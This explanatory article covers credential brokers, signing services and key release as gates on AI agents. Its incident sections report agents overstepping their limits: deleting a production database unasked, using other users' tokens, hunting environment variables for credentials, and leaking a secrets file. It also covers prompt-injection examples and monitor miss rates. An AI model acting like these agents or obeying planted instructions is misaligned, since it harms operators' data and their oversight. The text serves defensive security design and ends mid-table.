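# Gating AI agents' access to signing keys, decryption and credential brokers

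## What are credentials, signing keys and brokers, and how do AI agents use them?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as searching files, running commands, editing code and sending messages. Much of this work, such as reading a private code repository or publishing a software update, requires a credential, which is any secret that proves a right of access. Passwords, API keys (long random strings that a service issues to programs), tokens and cryptographic private keys are all credentials. An agent that holds a credential can do anything the credential permits, including things its user did not intend, if the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction that someone planted in text it read.

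Some engineers therefore put a separate service between the agent and the secret. A credential broker holds credentials and either uses them on the agent's behalf or issues short-lived substitutes. A signing service holds a private key and returns signatures without revealing the key. Either service can act as a gate, which is a check outside the agent that must pass before a protected operation runs.

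### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so other software must carry out its actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The developer lists the available operations, or tools, and the format of their inputs. When the model picks one, it emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary code runs the operation. The result goes back into the conversation, where the model reads it and picks the next step. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

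Ordinary code runs every operation, so there is always a place to put a check. But by default, that code often has all the rights of the person who started it. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for skills, which are add-on packages of scripts and written instructions. The host program runs the skill's command on the user's machine with the user's privileges, then inserts whatever the command prints into the model's context, the text the model uses to choose what to do next.

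### A bug to fix and a release to ship

Suppose a small firm sells accounting software. A customer reports a bug, and the firm asks a coding agent to fix it and release an update. The agent reads the customer's report and the source code, writes and tests a fix, and publishes the new version. To do this, it needs a token for the firm's code repository. It also needs a test database password, which the firm keeps encrypted in a configuration file. The release also needs the firm's signature, because customers' computers install only updates that carry it.

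Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, build their signing design around a similar case. They point out that nobody can approve the fix's exact content beforehand, because it doesn't exist until the agent has written it. If a programmer had already reviewed a finished patch and asked the agent only to apply it, the firm would know from the start exactly what the agent should submit for signing.

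### Bearer tokens

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sort the credentials they found in agent skills into nine types, from API keys and database passwords to the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. The repository token in the example would typically be a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard for this kind of credential, define it as a token that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can. The program sends the token with its request, and the server checks that the token is valid but doesn't require proof that it was issued to the sender, just as a cinema accepts a ticket from whoever holds it.

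A bearer token's scope (the actions and resources it covers) and expiry keep it from being as dangerous as a master password. The example token in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts 3,600 seconds. Hartman (2026) notes in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* that GitHub, the code-hosting service, can issue short-lived tokens that cover only named repositories. If the firm's agent leaked a token for one repository, the thief could use it only on that repository and only until it expired, whereas a permanent administrator's key would have neither limit.

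### Keys, hashes, signatures and encryption

The signature on the release rests on a pair of keys. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard for the technique, each signer has a private key, which must stay secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. Signing usually starts with a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always yields 256 bits, and changing one character of the file changes the digest. Write *m* for the file and *H* for the hash function. The signer computes

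*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

and publishes *s* next to the file. Anyone can then run

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*)

which succeeds, for practical purposes, only if that private key produced *s* for exactly that digest. A customer's computer that runs this check learns that the file is the one somebody signed, and that this somebody had the use of the firm's private key. It learns nothing about whether the firm meant to sign. There is a trap for signing services here too: one that receives only *H*(*m*) has a fingerprint in front of it and no way to read the file.

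Encryption also uses keys. It turns readable data into a form that only the holder of the decryption key can turn back. Keeping the data secret then depends on protecting that key. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains in its documentation that if you encrypt the key, you have to protect the key that encrypted it, and so on up to a root key. Encrypting the root key would only add another key to protect, so it has to be protected in some other way.

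It usually comes from a hardware security module (HSM). NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* describes a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and does the cryptographic processing itself. A key-management service offers such devices over a network. In AWS's version, callers send data for the service to encrypt, decrypt, sign or verify, and the keys never leave the HSMs in readable form.

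### Three operations

The agent's three needs in the release task correspond to three different operations, and they leave different things in its hands.

The repository token that the agent requests is a credential. If the service gives the agent the token, the agent can call the repository repeatedly until the token expires, and the service that issued it may have no record of the individual calls. A broker can instead keep the token and call the repository itself, which lets the agent use the credential without obtaining it.

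A request for a signature seems narrower, because the agent gets back a signature on one file and cannot turn it into a signature on another. The agent does not need the key, and if the key is held in an HSM, the agent cannot obtain it. But anyone with a copy of the file and the signature can present the two together from then on, even after the agent stops running.

The database password is encrypted. A service can either return the decrypted password to the agent or hand over the decryption key, which would also let the agent open everything else encrypted under that key. Both count as key release, which means handing over a decryption key or decrypted data after checking the requester. The check may include attestation, which is signed evidence of which software is running on which hardware. Once the password has entered the agent's context, the firm cannot take it back and can only change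 it. Because the decrypted data is itself a credential, a single release creates both the risk that the secret leaks and the risks of letting the agent hold a login.

### How secrets reach agents today

Most agents get their secrets without going through such a service. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes direct exposure as the dominant way of deploying agents, with secrets arriving through environment variables, local files or forwarding sockets. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts, and programs launched from that one normally inherit it. A forwarding socket is a local connection that lets a program request signatures for logging in to other machines without seeing the key. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted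 environment variables. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that tool servers running on the user's machine take their credentials from the environment.

Credentials are also often kept in files. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which one agent had 12 API keys, including a GitHub token, in a shell start-up file, and every user of the machine could access a second agent's credentials file. Some such files are also published online. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

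Chen and colleagues explain that a skill that runs locally inherits the full privileges of its host program, with no separate permission for each credential. Security researchers call this ambient authority. If the firm in the example kept the repository token and the signing key in a configuration file in the project folder, any script the agent ran could read both, even a script meant only to tidy the documentation.

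A secret can also reach the model as text. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace where an API key goes after a user pastes it into a chat or a developer writes it into the agent's instructions. Copies can end up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, all built to keep and retrieve text. Deleting the original message does not remove these copies.

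Keys can also leak less obviously, through printed output. Programmers sometimes add a line that prints a key while they are debugging. In an ordinary program, that line sends the key to a screen or a log. In an agent's skill, it also puts the key into the model's context, where an attacker can later plant an instruction to reveal it. Two studies describe this mechanism, but how often it happens is unclear. Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills from one marketplace, partly by running them with dummy credentials, and attributed 1,007 of the 1,371 issues caused by developers' carelessness to printing and logging. Li and colleagues screened all 48,682 skills in a different marketplace and confirmed only 22 leaks of this kind. They counted a case only if a genuine secret value reached the output, which excluded masked previews and bare variable names. That stricter rule probably explains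 some of the gap, and the marketplaces may also differ.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

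Programmers learned to fix a similar weakness in database software by marking which part of a query was an instruction and which was data. David C argues that language models cannot be fixed this way. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the developer's words and the candidate's. Training and filtering make attacks harder, but David C doubts that they will ever prevent every attack, and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do, using safeguards that do not rely on a model.

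A misled agent with credentials is worse than a misled chatbot because it can become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone else. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two parties but no way to specify which authority it meant to use for which file.

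The coding agent is in the compiler's position. It has the firm's authority to request signatures, and it reads a bug report that a stranger wrote. If the report contains a planted instruction and the agent obeys it, the signing service receives a request from the right agent, over a valid connection, for the wrong file. Sambrook and Sovio's central point about hardware is that an HSM prevents anyone from copying the key but can't distinguish a request the attacker prompted from one the firm intended. Once the agent has a working session with the HSM, the device signs both unless there are further checks.

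### Deciding and carrying out

Keeping the secret away from the agent therefore solves only part of the problem. Kenney and colleagues note that an agent that holds no secret can still invoke an authorised but destructive operation. Something has to judge the request, which is a separate job from holding the key.

Hartman's broker design, an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an adopted standard, uses one component to decide on requests and another to deliver credentials. The first must never touch credentials, and the second must never make policy decisions. In the release task, the deciding component would receive the agent's request for a repository token, check which agent is asking, for which repository and for how long, and send a signed approval or a refusal. It would hold no token, so it could not leak one. The delivering component would issue the token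 when it received the approval, without reassessing the request. The agent's own explanation of why it needs the token is recorded as evidence but does not determine the decision, because an attacker who controls what the agent reads can also shape its explanation.

In Jin and colleagues' design, the agent submits a request, and a single local broker both decides whether to allow it and carries it out. This is simpler to run on one machine, but an attacker who takes over the broker gets both the rules and the secrets. Hartman's split between a deciding component and a delivering component partly avoids this. An attacker who captured the deciding component would hold no credentials, but could still approve any request that the firm had not reserved for a person's approval, and the delivering component would act on it.

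## Why is one request for a signature, a key or a token a high-consequence action?

How strict a gate should be depends on what happens after it lets a request through. The firm can correct most of the coding agent's mistakes internally. If the agent writes a bad fix, a programmer can restore the earlier version and no customer ever sees it. But if the signing service signs the same fix, customers' computers will install it because they accept the firm's signature.

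Systems that receive a valid signature accept it without checking why it was made, since the signature doesn't show whether the firm meant to sign. Likewise, a bearer token doesn't show that the agent requested it after reading a stranger's bug report. The last chance to check whether the firm wants the operation is therefore before the service performs it. Key release fits this pattern only partly. A database accepts a decrypted password from anyone who sends it, but someone who is after customer records has them as soon as they can read the decrypted data, without any other system having to accept it.

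What the firm can repair afterwards also depends on the operation.

| | Signature on a release | Decrypted data or a decryption key | Access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm can undo | It can tell customers to reject the file or stop trusting the key, but cannot take back the harm on machines that installed it | It can change a password, but cannot make known data secret again | It can cancel the token; whether it can reverse the calls depends on the service and on backups |
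| How long the effect lasts | As long as any computer trusts the public key | Until the firm changes the password; for other data, as long as the data matters to anyone | The token works until it expires, but a deletion or a sent message outlasts it |
| Who relies on it | Anyone who checks the file against the public key | Any system that accepts the password; for other data, any reader | The service that accepts the token |
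| How far it spreads | To every customer who installs the file | For data, to every copy; for a key, to everything encrypted under it | To everything within the token's scope |

Even a token that expires quickly can be dangerous, because its scope can be much wider than the task. In the sample request in Hartman's broker design, an agent asks for a 60-second token to post a weekly summary to one channel of Slack, a workplace messaging service. An administrator decides how narrowly to limit such requests, from reading and writing anywhere in Slack down to writing in that channel only. Under the loosest setting, the agent could spend the minute reading other people's conversations. Cancelling the token early may not help. Hartman rates slow cancellation as a high-severity threat, because services often store earlier access decisions and may keep accepting a cancelled token for a while.

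### Stealing a secret and misusing it in place

An attacker can copy a credential and use it elsewhere, or leave it in place and get the agent to use it. Most work on protecting secrets has focused on preventing copying. Sambrook and Sovio describe how those protections developed. A software vault moves the key out of plain files and behind an interface, but loads it into the server's memory when a call comes in. An isolated container restricts which programs can access that memory, though a sufficiently privileged program still can. An HSM prevents this by keeping the key out of the computer's memory entirely.

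Each of these steps makes theft harder, but none of them, including the HSM, changes what a misled agent can request. Protections for tokens have the same limit. Hartman's design ties each token to a private key that the agent creates, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. But a misled agent has both the token and the key, so it will supply the required proof with every harmful call.

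*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes an attack that involves no credential theft. A personal assistant program summarises a user's incoming mail through an add-on that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email containing instructions that cause the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Changing the mailbox password afterwards would not bring the messages back.

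Preventing theft of the signing key is still worthwhile, because a thief with a copy can sign any number of files on their own computer without leaving a trace in the firm's logs. An attacker who works through the agent needs it to be running, has to stay within any quota the service sets, and leaves a record of each request. These limits reduce the number of bad signatures, but even one may be enough to cause serious harm.

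### How much a short lifetime helps

One common reply is that short-lived credentials solve most of this. The arithmetic looks impressive. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so a 60-second token is exposed for

60 / 7,776,000 = 1 / 129,600

of the time of a key that lasts 90 days. If a copy of each ended up in a log, and a thief came across the log at a random moment in those 90 days, the key would still work and the token almost certainly would not. Since so many secrets leak into logs, chat histories and files, this is a real gain.

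The protection from short-lived tokens shrinks if the agent keeps requesting new ones. An agent that obtains 100 one-minute tokens a day, one after another, gets 9,000 in 90 days. Their combined lifetime is 540,000 seconds, or about 7% of the period. The repeated requests don't help a thief who finds a single old token, but an attacker with ongoing access to the agent's machine can copy each token as it arrives.

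The damage an agent can do by misusing a token in place depends on how many calls fit into the token's lifetime, not on the fraction, because the agent requests the token just before using it and so always has a valid one. If each call takes half a second, the agent can make 120 calls in a minute. An agent needed only one to delete the production database of the software company PocketOS. To prevent that call by shortening the lifetime, the firm would have to make the token expire before any call could finish, which would also block the agent's legitimate work. Hartman relies on very short lifetimes as the main answer to slow cancellation, yet warns that "even a short-lived token can cause significant damage if misused."

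OWASP similarly lists logging and rate limits, which cap the number of actions in a given period, among the measures that limit damage without preventing it. A rate limit could cut those 120 calls to five, but the first would still go through. Limiting how long permission to sign lasts helps even less, because a one-minute permission can produce a signature that customers' computers accept for years.

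### Why agents differ from fixed services

Companies have long let servers sign files and use tokens without a person watching each request. For example, a build server turns source code into a program every night and signs the result. It runs the same steps in the same order, so an engineer can list in advance every request it should make and block the rest.

Hartman gives several reasons why this does not carry over to agents. An agent chooses which services to call. It can be misled by what it reads, an attack that does not work on a program with a fixed list of steps. It may need to write to Slack for one task and administer a code repository for the next, so no fixed set of permissions fits. It also acts for a user who is usually absent when it makes each call.

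Some evidence suggests that people find it hard to predict what access an agent will need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops and returns to the user. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude classified 12% of the reasons as requests for missing credentials, tokens or access. Some of those users may have withheld access on purpose. The easy way to avoid these interruptions is to grant broad access at the start, but that also gives a misled agent more access to misuse.

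Somebody or something has to examine the agent's request itself, because taking access away whenever the agent reads something from outside would block the release task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, recommends a version of that rule in which a model processing information from someone drops to that person's privileges. The idea came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It works well for an assistant that summarises mail from strangers, because strangers should not be able to send mail from the user's account. In the release task, however, the agent has to fix a bug reported by a customer who has no right to a release signature, so once it had read the report it could never request one. The firm could split the work between two agents, but the second would still have to use a fix that the first wrote after reading the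 report.

### The evidence on excessive permissions

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model too much power to act. It traces the problem to tools with functions the task does not need, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without confirmation. Permissions are too broad when, for example, a tool meant only to read a database connects through an account that can also change and delete records, or a tool meant to open one user's documents logs in with an account that can open everyone's.

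In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models, and for the first time compared practitioners' votes with a large body of incident records. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes excessive agency as "now number three" and as the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that excessive agency ranked sixth in the previous edition, and that the vote counted for 75% of the new ranking and 7,714 incidents for the other 25%. ReversingLabs, a company that sells software-security tools, reports that only 6,639 of those incidents had enough detail to classify.

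The ranking is therefore mostly a record of what practitioners worry about, which can differ widely from the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection, first on the list, would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams fight it hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases, which is plausible but difficult to check. Excessive agency does not need such an explanation, so the agreement that Bargury describes is better evidence than the third place itself. But the category covers functions and autonomy as well as permissions, and a ranking does not measure what share of agents hold credentials that are too broad. One of SANS's commentators says that teams too often give agents full access so that things "just work." This is an experienced person's impression, and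 nobody in these sources has measured it.

### Which requests need a strict gate

Another objection is that strict checks would mainly slow agents down, because most of what they do is harmless. Anthropic's study supports the premise. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it was software engineering. Claude assigned the labels and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

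Even so, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 calls. Irreversible calls surely don't fall evenly across tasks, since an agent that tidies documentation may never make one, while an agent that publishes releases makes one with every job it finishes. If they did fall evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had some human involvement, against 67% on complex ones. The low overall share of irreversible calls is an argument for checking them strictly, because a firm that can pick them out has to slow down fewer than one call in a hundred.

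High-consequence actions are harder to pick out than the figure suggests. Anthropic judged each call separately and could not follow how calls combined into longer sequences, and Hartman warns that requests from several agents can each look harmless but together drain a company's data. Token requests are particularly hard to judge because the harm comes from the calls that follow, while the request itself looks reversible because the token will expire. David C's standard is to assume the damage could be as bad as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. By that standard, a gate should assess a token request by the worst call that the token's scope allows, regardless of what call the agent says it plans to make.

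Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to gates more generally in the ReversingLabs article. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it doesn't exist until the agent runs, and that firms should instead detect failures quickly and let the system correct itself. This is good advice for a bad fix that is still in the repository, but it fails for errors that can't be undone, such as leaking a customer list, however quickly the firm detects them.

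A request needs a strict gate if the worst operation it permits would have effects the firm cannot reverse, or if people outside the firm would act on the result before the firm could notice a mistake. A strict gate checks the particular operation at the moment of execution, against something the agent could not have altered, and refuses the request if it cannot make the check.

In the release task, an automatic check is enough for a token that only lets the agent propose changes to one repository, because the repository keeps the earlier versions, but not for a token that also permits deleting the repository. The test database password needs little protection if the records are invented, but a strict gate if they are a copy of real customers' accounts. The release signature always needs a strict gate. Hartman's approval levels could mislead an administrator here, because they allow automatic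 approval for requests that are low-risk, authorised in advance and in line with the agent's usual behaviour. A firm that publishes an update every week will see a signing request every week, and an administrator could easily mark such a familiar request as low-risk.

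## What have AI agents done with credentials left within their reach?

A gate can only check requests that go through it. In most incidents that companies have publicly described, the agent didn't have to request access because it could already read a working credential in a file or environment variable. The deletion of PocketOS's production database is the best-documented case, since both the company and its cloud provider published accounts of it.

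### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, and it rents servers and storage from the cloud provider Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that stores a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database that customers were using, and deleting it took nine seconds.

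On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway published its side the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He agrees about the request itself but not about all the circumstances.

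| | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Token scope | PocketOS made the token to add and remove web domains, but it could do anything in Railway's API. Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource | Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment. This token covered the whole account, and Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious |
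| Confirmation | Railway's API asked for none | The API deleted at once, while Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action |
| Backups | Railway kept a volume's backups inside that volume, so they disappeared with it | Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. The deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable |
| Recovery | Railway could not say whether it was possible | Railway recovered all the data |

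The dates explain most of the conflict in press reports about whether PocketOS lost its data. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) repeats Crane's early statement that three months of reservations were gone, but adds that both companies now say the data is back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Leib also quotes Crane as saying that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when Crane and Railway's chief executive got in touch, about two days after the deletion. The lasting damage was therefore a weekend of disrupted business and a lot of manual work. It would have been far worse if Railway had not kept copies that PocketOS didn't know about.

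The dispute over token scope is harder to settle. If Abdelwahab is right, Crane was wrong to say that Railway had no way to limit a token to one environment. But most of the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. The exception is a system that lets users grant specific permissions to outside apps. A token for managing a live website's domains has to work in production, and Abdelwahab does not say that a narrower token could not have deleted volumes there. Even if PocketOS had chosen the narrowest suitable token, the agent might still have been able to delete the database.

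Much of the attention went to the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its safety rules. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain an earlier action generates an explanation that fits the conversation but may not match what produced the action. One of the rules it quoted was about destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and did not mention storage volumes. Crane's conclusion, which doesn't depend on the confession, is that written rules are only advice to a model, so the enforcement has to be in the API and the tokens.

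### What a broker would have changed

If a broker had held the domain token, the agent would not have found it in a file. If the broker had only allowed adding and removing domains, the agent could not have used it to delete a volume, even though the token allowed that. But a broker that gave the agent a short-lived token with the same scope would not have prevented the deletion.

PocketOS would also have had to find and remove every old copy of the token. Abdelwahab says that Railway had already built protections against accidental deletion, and that the agent bypassed them by calling an older interface directly. Abdelwahab also claims an agent cannot go rogue through Railway's newer MCP server, because the server offers a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, since an agent can still misuse those tools. The server also would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent had a token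 that worked without it.

Railway's fix applies whichever route a request takes. Its API now holds every deletion for 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups. An agent can still send the wrong request, but the customer can reverse it if someone notices within those 48 hours.

### METR's stolen key

An agent can also give a credential away. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, disclosed in August that an outsider had obtained one of its API keys this way. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, with a web application for controlling them. The server held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately put the application on the internet, behind a Google login.

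An AI tool had written the application with a fail-open fault, so when the login check stopped working, the application let everyone in. For several days, anyone who found the site could give the agents instructions. An outsider asked an agent for its API key, got it, and set up a way to return to the server. Over the next three weeks, the outsider used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR believes that the outsider reached no sensitive information, and its security consultants checked its findings.

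METR explains that nobody noticed partly because its staff often run very large experiments and had grown used to error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that had hit those limits. METR was not paying for the credits, so it received no bill, and the developer offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

A broker outside the agent's reach would have prevented the theft of the key, because the agent would have had no key to reveal. The outsider could still have used the models, since someone who can give an agent instructions can have it send requests through the broker, and someone who can log in to the server can probably send them directly. But all these requests would have had to go through one server, which METR could have switched off.

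The broker could also have imposed the missing spending limit, because every call would have passed through it. A cap of $1,000 a day would have limited the outsider to $21,000 over three weeks. All of this assumes that the researcher would have used the broker. The researcher had put an organisation's key on a personal machine, and someone in a hurry could still do that with a broker in place. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside machines, and now reviews applications before researchers put them online. It has also added spending alerts to keys where it can.

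### A secrets file sent ten times

An agent can expose secrets without an attacker or a deletion. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that NordLayer, a security company, observed through its monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

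The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time sent the contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then told the engineer that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

TechRadar mentions no theft, so the known harm is having to replace the credentials. The company had no check that limited the assistant to the one token it needed or kept secrets out of what it sent to the AI service. A broker could have let the assistant use the GitLab token without seeing it, but the other secrets would have stayed exposed until someone moved them out of the file. NordLayer sells monitoring for this problem, and outsiders cannot check the details because TechRadar does not name the customer. However,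 the account closely matches research on how secrets leak through printed output.

In NordLayer's second case, an employee wanted an assistant to read internal documentation, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block this. The employee asked whether creating an API token would give the assistant access instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. A broker in front of the MCP connection would not have prevented this, because the employee could create a new credential that the broker did not manage. The company would have had to restrict who could create tokens in the documentation system.

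### What AI developers have recorded

AI developers have seen their own agents take credentials nobody gave them. Anthropic described two cases in the system card (a report on testing and known problems) it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one, a user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token it knew belonged to a different user, and used it without asking.

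In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer and used it to message a Slack bot from its user's account, in a public channel, to ask for the information. This case is less clear-cut because someone had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that computer. Anthropic mentions no lasting harm from either case. In both cases, the model's access depended only on which tokens it could find.

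Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds two cases from the company's internal incident log. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Another got a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card for a later Anthropic model, lists cases in which that model obtained credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API.

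OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability in July 2026 used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four outside services. A leftover signing key can be more dangerous than a leftover password because its holder may be able to make new credentials. Another internal OpenAI model did this when it created an administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

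Telling Opus 4.6 not to take unapproved actions helps only sometimes. Anthropic found that extra instructions made the model noticeably safer in coding tests. But when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, it often worked around obstacles in ways the user had not approved, even when its instructions discouraged this.

### Error, manipulation and overreach

Anthropic's engineers give four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may understand the user's goal but go further than the user would approve. It may misjudge what an action will affect. A planted instruction may redirect it. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though the engineers say they do not currently see this in practice.

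The GitHub case is the clearest example of overreach, since the model knew that the token was someone else's. That should have stopped it, but it deliberately went ahead in order to finish the user's task, not to pursue a hidden aim. PocketOS seems to combine overreach with error. The agent took a token made for another purpose and deleted something without being asked, but if its later explanation is accurate, it also mistook production data for staging data. The assistant that kept sending the secrets file mostly made an error, and the project's own instructions had led it to the file. A Claude model also mostly made an error in an Anthropic hacking exercise that SecurityWeek describes. It used a password from a third party's system because it thought the system was part of the exercise.

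In the METR case, an outsider manipulated the agent, but not through prompt injection in the usual sense. The broken login had put the outsider in the position of a legitimate user, so they did not need to hide an instruction in a document. Some of the evidence on prompt injection comes from researchers looking for weaknesses rather than from reported losses. Microsoft (2026), for example, found that Claude Code's GitHub integration could expose the secrets of automated build workflows when the agent read untrusted text on GitHub. The finding does not show that anyone used this weakness to steal a secret.

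The causes call for somewhat different remedies. An agent that searches for a token because it has no login might stop if it had an easy, approved way to get access, although that is untested in these cases. Approved access would not stop an agent that obeys an attacker. Blocking the harmful action works whatever the cause, as Anthropic's engineers point out, but the gate then needs information about what the user authorised.

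Judging whether a user has authorised an action is difficult even for a system built to do it. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check actions before they run. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the second model let 17% through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

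### How often this happens

A dozen public cases can't show how often agents misuse credentials. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views and METR chose to publish its investigation, but a company whose agent borrowed a colleague's token and did no harm has little reason to announce it, and may never find out. Nobody publishes a count of the sessions in which an agent came across a stray credential and left it alone, so there is no total to compare the public cases with.

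Anthropic has come closest to measuring how often this happens. A monitoring model checked about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions during internal coding work. Anthropic reports that it found "occasional incidents" of the kinds its staff had described, including aggressive attempts to acquire tokens, but does not say how many. The engineers collected the 52 actions in the auto mode test because something had gone wrong, so those can't be used to estimate a rate either. With so few cases, the test's 17% miss rate is also uncertain, and the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

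Comparisons between models are more informative, but they also have limits. Anthropic reported in its February system card that Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor in test scenarios that included deleting data volumes. Two months later, Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's volume. The deletion doesn't contradict the test results, because a model that makes a mistake less often will still make it sometimes when many people use it.

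OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover every kind of serious misbehaviour, not just the misuse of credentials. If that ratio held in real work, a firm that switched to the newer model and gave it twice as many tasks would get about as many flags as before.

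## How does a broker let an agent use a secret without holding it?

In most of the incidents above, the agent could read a working credential. A broker has to keep the credential out of the agent's reach while still letting the agent's legitimate calls succeed. Hartman's March 2026 draft, *Credential Broker for Agents*, describes three designs for this.

With a proxy, the agent sends its call to the broker instead of the service. The broker checks the agent's session, adds the real API key, forwards the call and returns the answer. The key travels from the broker to the service and never passes through the agent.

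With a minted token, the broker uses a permanent credential to obtain a temporary, narrower one from the service. It gives this token to the agent, which then calls the service directly. AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and GitHub all support this design, and Hartman recommends it wherever it is available.

The remaining design is for services that offer only permanent keys. The broker gives the agent the real key and immediately schedules its cancellation for when the task ends or a time limit passes. Hartman discourages using this design for anything new.

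| | Proxy that adds the secret | Minted short-lived token | Long-lived secret, revoked after use |
|---|---|---|---|
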